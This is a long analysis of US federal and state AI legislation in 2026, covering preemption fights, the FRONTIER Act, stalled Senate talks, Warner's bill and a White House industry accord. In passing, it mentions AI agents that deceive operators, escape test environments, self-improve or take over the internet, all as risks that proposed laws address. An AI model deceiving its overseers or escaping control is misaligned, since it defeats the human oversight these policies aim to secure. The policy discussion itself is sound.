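4. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. It must begin within 90 days of the list's publication.
5. The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.
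6. Trump's advisers draft a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws.

Section 8 of the order bars that draft law from overriding state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on how state governments buy and use AI. The advisers may add other subjects. The child-safety exemption addresses one of Blackburn's main objections. But section 8 restricts only the draft law, so the task force can still sue a state over a child-safety law if the attorney general thinks that law is unlawful.

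Commerce was late with the list and had not published it when the law firm Jenner & Block analyzed the first big court case in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay mattered because the broadband penalty applies only to states on the list, and the FCC's deadline does not start until Commerce publishes it. The administration did issue a national legislative framework in March 2026, apparently the proposal that section 8 called for.

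On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect on June 30. The law places duties on both developers and users of AI systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex but permits some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

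As Jenner & Block noted, the department did not mention any effect on interstate commerce in its complaint, or the task force in its press statement. So in the administration's most prominent case against a state AI law, its lawyers made Cruz's argument about ideology and left out the patchwork of state laws. They may have thought the ideology argument was legally stronger, but it has nothing to do with whether Colorado was helping China.

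Colorado then repealed the law. According to Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news site, a draft of the replacement would take effect in January 2027. Anyone an AI system turned down for a job or a loan would have a right to a plain explanation and could ask a human to review the decision. The lawsuit may have hurried the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original law once because of doubts within the state. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was still using the old law as its main example in a proposal against state AI laws.

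In August the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion without joining a case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Cruz's Take It Down Act addresses the same harm. The case probably would not reassure parents who worried about the carve-outs.

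Some state officials wanted the federal government to regulate AI too. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately set up a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). The administration was also taking on some enforcement. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported in November that a new group would coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI.

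### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It paired an override of state AI laws with a set of federal rules, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. On July 23 they introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

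| | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors check that a company follows its safety framework and that the framework is good enough | A yearly audit for large developers; continuous assessment by a licensed auditor for the largest |
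| Power to stop a model | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | The commerce secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use |
| State laws it would block | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| When the override ends | After three years | No end date given |

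Both versions leave general laws and rules on how people use AI to the states. Both also treat loss of control as a catastrophic risk when it could cause mass harm. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is much stronger than anything in Josh Hawley's testing bill. It works as follows:

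1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and can then issue a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. A final order requires a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
3. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
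4. Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised measures like the June ban on two Anthropic models, at least when officials cited that kind of risk. Unlike the June ban, the secretary's power could also cover a model kept inside the company. But the power would be useful only if the secretary were willing to use it, and Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted Washington not to interfere with the industry.

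The race argument is more relevant here than to state reporting rules, because a suspension would stop an American company's work on a model. But it would stop work on only that model, and only for as long as the danger lasted, while the company's rivals carried on.

### Who opposed the bills

The June draft drew opposition from both parties, industry and unions. Chip Roy of Texas, one of the most conservative members of the House, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology industry group, disliked the "aggressive auditing regime", which it thought could expose trade secrets. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for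 Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. The White House wanted preemption but, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), had been skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

Groups worried about catastrophe also objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think it justified overriding the states. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". LawAI, a research group on AI law, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but advised Congress not to pass it without narrowing the override and strengthening federal powers.

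Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went too far in saying that the draft traded away existing child-safety and civil-rights laws "for nothing in return". The draft would have required audits that no federal law required, and it explicitly spared state laws on the use of AI. But the line between development and use is hard to draw. If a state required a chatbot company to train its model not to flirt with children, a court would have to decide whether that law regulates how people use the chatbot or how the company builds it.

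Reports conflicted over the draft's effect on existing laws. The Washington Examiner reported that Illinois's new frontier law would survive, but Roll Call reported that Trahan's office listed it with California's and New York's among the laws the bill would "federalize". Her office's summary of the FRONTIER Act also lists Illinois's law as a target, so the Examiner was probably wrong.

The July bill addressed part of this criticism by blocking fewer kinds of state law. Its supporters stressed that it left small companies alone. Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). ARI considered the bill better than the draft but still opposed the override, and objected that employees would have no way to report violations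 (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

On November 19, after Democrats won the midterms, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). If a revised bill let states keep stricter laws, it would meet the main objection from ARI and Steinhauser. But it would also remove the industry's main reason to accept federal audits, since companies would still have to follow California's rules wherever those were stricter. Trahan will probably need fewer Republican votes in the new Congress, but she would still need Trump's signature.

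### Cruz and Blackburn again

Blackburn is open to preemption in principle. The full name of her own federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos." But the bill would also give developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. In 2025 she had objected to giving up state protections before Congress had passed any of its own. Cruz saw less need for new federal duties and, as his SANDBOX Act showed, was just as impatient with existing ones.

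Their dispute returned to the Senate floor on September 30, 2026. Blackburn asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects, for her NO FAKES Act. The act would give every American a federal property right in their own voice and likeness, so they could sue over AI-generated fakes. Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, says he objected on free speech grounds, concerned that the bill might cover satire, such as The Onion's, or the AI-generated videos that Trump often shares.

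Free speech is a reasonable concern with a law like this, since a parody also uses someone's likeness without permission. Yet Cruz had voted for the bill in committee that summer. Chris Coons of Delaware, a Democratic cosponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Republicans had also tried to combine NO FAKES with preemption and children's online safety in one package, which would have given both Blackburn and Cruz something they wanted. Cruz reportedly told Trump in the Oval Office that the package could not realistically pass the Senate. Neither senator's argument on September 30 depended on China or the risk of extinction.

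### Does the view of existential risk decide the matter?

Republicans do not divide over preemption according to whether they take the danger from AI seriously.

| Republican | On the danger | On overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | A hoax, later something manageable | In favor |
| Ted Cruz | May be real | In favor |
| Thom Tillis | "It's not a hoax" | Cast the only vote to keep the 2025 moratorium |
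| Jay Obernolte | Serious enough for audits and emergency powers | In favor, in exchange for federal rules |
| Josh Hawley | Serious enough to investigate | Opposed the 2025 moratorium |
| Marsha Blackburn | Stresses harm to children and artists | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; open to an override that comes with federal protections |
| Chip Roy | Not part of his reported objection | Opposed |

Republicans' positions on the moratorium depend less on whether they think AI is dangerous than on how much power they think states should have, how far they trust large technology companies and which state laws they have in mind. Cruz and Hawley both think the danger may be real, but Cruz supported the moratorium and Hawley opposed it. Trump also supported it, though he disagrees with Cruz about the danger. Someone thinking of Colorado's rules on discrimination will probably like preemption more than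 someone thinking of Tennessee's protection for singers.

Republicans' views on existential risk matter more when they discuss what should replace the state laws. Someone who considers the danger imaginary would see no added existential risk if Congress overrode California's safety law and put nothing in its place. Someone who considers it real would object, and three years is a long time to wait when Amodei thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within one. That person could reasonably accept the FRONTIER Act, which replaces three states' reporting rules with a federal power to stop a dangerous model. But conservatives who oppose any override would still vote against it, and so might Republicans who want preemption without the audits. Preemption was also one of the obstacles in Thune's Senate talks with Amy Klobuchar.

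## Why no catastrophic-risk bill passed the Senate in 2026

John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz privately negotiated the Senate bill with the best chance of becoming law. Thune decided what reached the floor, Cruz could take the bill through the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar could bring Democratic votes. All three said they wanted to address catastrophic risks from AI. The main disputes were over who should test AI models and whether a federal law should override state laws.

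### What the draft reportedly contained

The senators had published no text by mid-September, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from leaks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on four unnamed people, including two Senate aides and a lobbyist. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds a detail about the commerce secretary's role.

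| Term | How it would work | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers work with government experts to verify and test their models | Klobuchar, in a public statement |
| Duty of care | Companies must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Two Senate aides (leak) |
| Proof of precautions | The commerce secretary can ask a developer to show that it is taking reasonable steps | A Senate aide and a lobbyist (leak) |
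| Power to block | The government can stop the release of a model it judges unsafe, and the company can challenge this in federal court | Unnamed sources (leak); the extent of the power was still under discussion |
| State laws | The federal law would override state AI laws | Unnamed sources (leak); Cruz also asked for this in public |

People sometimes leak draft terms to win support for them and sometimes to provoke opposition. The leaked terms in the table are therefore better evidence of what the senators were discussing than of what they had agreed on.

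A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, like the one a doctor owes a patient. It is flexible, because Congress doesn't have to predict every way a model could go wrong. But courts often judge what is reasonable by what other companies in the industry do, and that standard could be far too low for superintelligence. According to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If no other lab had one either, a company without a plan might still count as careful. A duty of care would probably do more about known dangers, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.

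The power to block a release would not depend on what other companies do. On this point, the Republican leadership was discussing a stronger measure than the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, which lets a developer release its model whatever the tests show. But the leaks describe a power over releases only, so, like the June ban, it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Cruz described the bill more narrowly than the leaks did. He wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks that involve biological or nuclear threats. Such threats usually come from misuse. A bill limited to them would apply to an AI system that escaped its makers' control only if the system also made or used biological or nuclear weapons. It would address only a small part of what Jacob Coxon feared.

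OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company did, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Overriding state laws would benefit OpenAI, which would otherwise have to follow the rules of California, New York and Illinois. Cruz complained that month about giant companies that wanted the government to protect them from competitors, yet he was helping to write a bill that one of those companies liked. He could reply that the draft reportedly covered only the most advanced models, so its costs would fall on OpenAI and not on small rivals.

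### What Maria Cantwell objected to

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations, although she had previously given feedback. She posted her concerns on X on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far a law should go but still considered their bill the most likely to advance that year.

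Cantwell's two main objections were to a light-touch approach and to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On September 15 she told the Senate that her colleagues should "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants", and asked for independent testing and strong federal standards, Roll Call reported. Her second objection left room for a deal in which the states gave up some power in return for strict federal rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had taken a similar position on preemption.

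On October 7 Cantwell published a framework of her own, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes. It set out principles without any legislative text. The part on frontier models would work like this:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency within the Commerce Department, sets safety standards and updates them as the risks change. They cover loss of control and agents that escape secure test environments, and they also apply to open-source models.
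2. The government and outside groups test models continuously against those standards.
3. Independent auditors confirm that developers comply.
4. Developers publicly disclose the risks they know of and what they are doing about them. They also report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

Cantwell left the penalties for later. A Democratic committee aide said they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

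The aide also said that government experts would be better at checking whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, because that takes national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division seems sensible, because some of the government's knowledge of weapons is secret and many of the people who study deceptive models work at private organizations. It might also have helped with the dispute over testing in the Thune talks.

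Continuous testing has a serious weakness with open-source models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, even if a later test shows that the model is dangerous. For these models, the test before release matters most.

Cantwell's framework explicitly covers loss of control, so it is closer to the September warnings than Cruz's description of his own bill is. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, the Indiana Republican, that would have directed NIST's AI center to write voluntary testing standards, but by October she wanted compulsory ones. Since Cruz and Cantwell both moved toward regulation over that period, the distance between them may not have shrunk much.

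### How the talks stalled

Cruz had scheduled a markup on AI before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. (At a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate.) The September warnings briefly made action look likely. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Gold and Wu thought the talks could still advance that week.

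Thune told reporters on September 15 that he thought the bill was the "right approach" but that, with everything else going on, he would have to see "if it gets any traction". The next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut".

By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar had both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any markup would have to wait until the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress, and he added, "I’m frustrated by that." Earlier that month, Klobuchar had said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

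Klobuchar's condition matters because Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. If a company tests its own model, it chooses what to test and may stop once the results are good enough. If the government runs the tests, it needs skilled staff and access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Private testers could supply the skills, but they may depend on the companies for income. None of these choices is obviously wrong, so senators who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe can easily disagree about them.

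Cruz's frustration was probably sincere, though he was partly responsible for the delay. He could have kept the summer markup, which would have given the committee a text to argue about before the warnings came out. He could also have held one in September without Democratic support, since Republicans had a majority on the committee. But a bill that passed the committee on party lines would not have passed the Senate, because Republicans began that Congress with 53 seats and needed at least seven Democrats to end debate.

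### Warner's request on September 29

Later on September 29, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to get around the stalled talks. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored it. According to Roll Call, it would do the following:

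- Create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, which would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers.
- Make frontier developers give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
- Make them put safety plans in place.
- Make them report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat to national security.

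Some of these duties are mild. Warner's ordinary deadline for reporting a serious incident is 30 days, twice what California already allows. The 45-day wait is half the maximum in the voluntary order that Trump declined to sign in May. Even a company that stopped all its other work during the wait would lose a month and a half from an American lead of about seven months. The board's power to write binding standards is the strongest part of the bill, and the effect on the industry would depend mostly on what those standards required.

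Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. His complaints concerned the authority of the board and the Commerce Department, the patchwork of state laws and the race with China. He also said that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and that he was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

The complaint about haste is fair. The bill was so new that it had no number, and no committee had had a chance to amend it. Warner was asking 99 colleagues to approve a new regulator without a debate or a recorded vote. But his main idea was older than the text. In July he had announced a plan that included mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). The "closed" complaint is weaker, because Cruz's own bill was still secret and the senior Democrat on his committee had no part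 in writing it.

Cruz did not explain what the "independent judges" he wanted would do. Companies can usually challenge an agency's decisions in court already, so he presumably wanted something more. He may have meant that the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. This would protect companies from a careless or vindictive official, a reasonable worry after the improvised restrictions of June. But it could be too slow in an emergency, unless the law let the government act first and go to a judge within a few days.

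The objection about China applies much more to a shutdown than to a 45-day wait. It would be more convincing if it were about standards the board might write later.

Warner argued on the Senate floor that his request was "really simple" and "as pared down as possible". He said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, and warned that if Congress got safety wrong, it might also fail on jobs, liability and national security. Schatz asked whether companies about to go public would really regulate themselves instead of maximizing the value of the offering. Andy Kim of New Jersey thought the bill could be part of an approach that would "help us maintain control".

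Warner must have known that a single senator could block his request. Curi had reported in July that AI was at the center of Warner's reelection campaign, and the request, made five weeks before the election, let him show voters that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill. He may still have been sincere, since the leadership had just given up on committee action and he had no other quick way to get the bill to the floor. Two days later he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). By then the Senate had left Washington, and Warner did not expect it back until after November 3.

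### Johnson and Barrasso

Any Senate bill would also have needed to pass the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson was not in a hurry. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported in mid-September that some House Democrats wanted him to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. On September 15, Johnson invited the companies to police themselves, rejected a development moratorium because of China, and called the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity overstated. But neither the Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft nor Warner's bill would have halted AI development, so a lawmaker could accept his point about China and still vote for either.

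On September 29, after the companies agreed on a voluntary accord at the White House, Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue deliberating. He praised the industry's own statement of principles but did not commit to any legislation or say what a law should contain.

John Barrasso of Wyoming, who counts and gathers Republican votes as the party's Senate whip, gave a more practical reason for inaction. He told Roll Call on September 15 that discussions were continuing but that he did not see a solution ready for a vote. He mentioned the short time before the recess and the party's other legislative priorities, and did not call the danger a hoax or describe regulation as a gift to China. Several senators said that AI had not come up in any depth at the Republicans' policy lunch that day, a week after Coxon resigned and a day after Trump's "hoax" post.

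### How much each obstacle mattered

The alarm in September didn't lead to a law that month because only three weeks passed between Coxon's resignation and the collapse of the talks, and Congress seldom passes a complicated bill that fast. Lack of time doesn't explain why no bill passed during the rest of the year, since Thune and Klobuchar had already got similar legislation through committee in the previous Congress.

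The effect of Trump's opposition is harder to assess because no bill reached him. A likely veto gives party leaders less reason to use floor time and political favors on a bill. His opposition may have contributed to the failure of the talks, which still seemed able to advance that week when he posted about the "hoax" on September 14. Two days later there was almost no chance left. But the talks were already in trouble, since Cantwell had gone public with her concerns on September 9.

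The White House also opposed the chip export bills, yet leaders in both chambers agreed to put them in the annual defense bill. Those bills had published texts and a House committee's approval. The catastrophic-risk bill had neither, so its supporters had nothing to attach to the defense bill. This suggests that the lack of an agreed text was a bigger obstacle than the threat of a veto.

Democratic objections are part of the reason there was no bill text. Cruz needed only about seven Democrats and might have found them without Cantwell, but Klobuchar also insisted on government involvement in testing. Some Democrats may have preferred to wait because they expected to win seats in November. But Warner and Schatz asked for a vote in September, and Schatz wanted Congress to take up the issue in the lame-duck session, or before the election if an AI catastrophe happened first.

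Republicans had more control over the outcome because they set the agenda in both chambers, but they wanted incompatible things. Hawley wanted compulsory testing, Cruz wanted to preempt state laws and give judges a role, Johnson was content with self-regulation, and Trump wanted no new law. Preemption was especially damaging because it loses votes in both parties. Republicans such as Hawley had opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws, and each Republican vote lost over preemption has to be replaced by a vote from a Democrat, who is even less likely to accept it.

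*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that attributes much of the delay to rivalry between committees. Several committees share responsibility for AI, and their leaders compete for control and credit. This rivalry probably slowed legislation, especially in the House, where the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the FRONTIER Act by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would no longer advance. It explains less about the Thune talks, in which the chair of the main committee and the majority leader both took part.

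On this evidence, the immediate cause of the failure was the disagreement over testing and state laws, and both parties contributed to it. Republican leaders bear more of the responsibility because they could have started earlier and did not treat the bill as urgent. Trump's hostility gave them little reason to make it a priority. The division over whether AI could destroy humanity mattered less, since the three negotiators could have written a law on biological and nuclear catastrophes without settling that question.

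### The lame-duck session and the change of control

The Democrats won both chambers on November 3, which made Cruz's suggestion of a lame-duck markup less realistic. Democrats who disliked his terms in September had even less reason to accept them in December, since their party could write its own bill in January. One argument for accepting anyway was that Trump would probably be more willing to sign a bill supported by Thune and Cruz than one written by Cantwell.

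By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A week later, Faisal wrote that months of hearings had produced no consensus bill and that none of the main proposals had reached a floor vote. Chip exports were the only part of AI policy that advanced in the lame-duck session.

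*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) notes that Democrats will take over both chambers and gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027. Cantwell could then return as chair of the Commerce Committee. If she does, her framework will probably be the starting point for a Senate bill, and Cruz's draft will become a list of what Republicans want in exchange for their votes.

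John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote on November 19 to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new majority. In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published, he asked for a plan on AI from the first day. He wanted support for outside evaluators, measures against cyberattacks and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance on their own "beyond our ability to control them". Such a ban addresses loss of control directly and goes well beyond anything that leaked from the Thune talks. The argument about the race with China would also be stronger against a ban than against a testing rule, because if AI increasingly builds better AI, the United States could lose its lead under a ban that China did not copy.

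Hickenlooper also proposed a Select Committee on AI. A select committee deals with one subject, and the Senate decides how long each one lasts and whether it can write bills or only investigate. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Ruben Gallego of Arizona had filed a resolution to create one. Faisal reports that Gallego's version could subpoena executives and records of their communications and finances. Gallego's office said it would cover national security, jobs, children, elections and energy, among other subjects, as well as how to set up safeguards while keeping the American lead.

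A select committee might build the expertise that most senators lack, and it could force companies to hand over documents about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It is less likely to speed up legislation. If rivalry between committees slowed AI bills in 2026, another committee could slow them further, unless the existing ones gave up some of their authority. Hickenlooper wrote that the select committee would complement the existing ones, which suggests that they would keep their authority.

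Cruz has reasons to oppose the plan. He will probably be the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which has the most to lose from a competing panel, and he has argued against new AI bodies since at least 2023. Republicans could also block it. The Senate can create a select committee by a simple majority, but it needs 60 votes to end debate on the resolution if opponents prolong it.

### What Cruz can do from the minority

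Cruz will lose the power to schedule hearings and markups, so he will no longer be able to keep a bill in committee by leaving it off the agenda. He will still be able to object to unanimous consent, as he did when Warner sought it, but an objection will matter less when the majority leader supports a bill and is willing to give it floor time.

His vote and his influence over other Republicans may become more important. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and 11 to override a veto if every senator voted. Hawley might be one of the four, and Republicans who called for guardrails in September might be the others. Finding 11 would be much harder without the help of someone like Cruz or Thune, and overriding a veto would also require a two-thirds majority in the House.

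A bill that Cruz helped to write would therefore have a better chance than one Democrats wrote alone of getting Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In return, Cruz would probably want the bill to preempt state laws and limit the regulator's discretion. Democrats could refuse and attach their rules to a bill that Trump needs, as supporters of the chip controls did with the defense bill. They would still have to get that larger bill past Republican senators.

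Cruz could also use Democrats' distrust of the Commerce Department. Warner's bill, the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act would all give new powers to the department or its secretary. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, promised on November 23 to investigate what he called "corrupt abuse of power" by Howard Lutnick and the department. Democrats would find it awkward to accuse Lutnick of corruption and then trust him to decide which AI models are safe. They might find Cruz's demand for independent judges more attractive while Trump appoints the regulators.

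## Voluntary agreements and executive action in place of a law

While the Senate talks failed, the Trump administration dealt with frontier models through voluntary agreements and laws Congress had passed for other purposes. The most prominent agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from six companies signed on September 29, 2026, the same day Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill.

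### Federal testing before September

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, depends on developers' consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. The consulting firm EY noted that CAISI's May 2026 agreements were also voluntary.

Anthropic had already limited its Claude Mythos Preview model in April to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good tool. Fortune reported that Anthropic added another 150 organizations on June 2.

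Trump signed his scaled-back order the same day, applying much the same idea to future models. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A power company, for example, could use that month to look for weaknesses in its systems. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), also created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks for AI models.

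The draft that Trump shelved in May after the industry objected had specified 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final version, which required little of them. Warner welcomed it too, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday).

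A 30-day window gives the testers very little time. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a proposal to make CAISI's tests compulsory, because developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. It warned that such a rule would restrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its tests on time. The problem is worse under a voluntary program, since a company that dislikes the testers' progress can stop cooperating.

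### The confidential framework of August

The June order led to a more detailed framework for this testing, which the White House kept confidential. According to the fullest account, a personal blog post titled *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. Companies could submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, and a classified threshold determined which models qualified.

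One blog is weak evidence, but the 30 days match the order, and a letter to Trump confirms that the framework existed. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, advocacy groups asked him to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government "priority access" to models.

The White House may have had good reasons to keep the threshold secret. For instance, if it depends on how well a model can attack computer systems, publishing it could show foreign governments which abilities worry American officials most. But that doesn't justify keeping the rest of the program secret. Because the program is voluntary and confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a company submitted its latest model or fixed the problems testers found.

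### What the six companies signed

The accord, unlike the framework, also covers models that a company is still training. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg got the idea from a conversation with Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang and administration officials helped shape it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico's reporting.

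Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The text is less than 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through its four "layers" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

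1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
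4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Banks manage risk in a similar way, with one group that runs the controls, another that checks them and a board committee that oversees both. But banks also answer to government examiners, while the accord gives no role to anyone above the board. The board may not be very independent, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who displease him.

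Each company also decides what its controls are, and the auditor assesses only whether they work, so a company could choose weak controls, apply them faithfully and pass. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have made auditors judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough. Musk remarked that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The audits are less independent than that description suggests, because each company chooses its own auditor.

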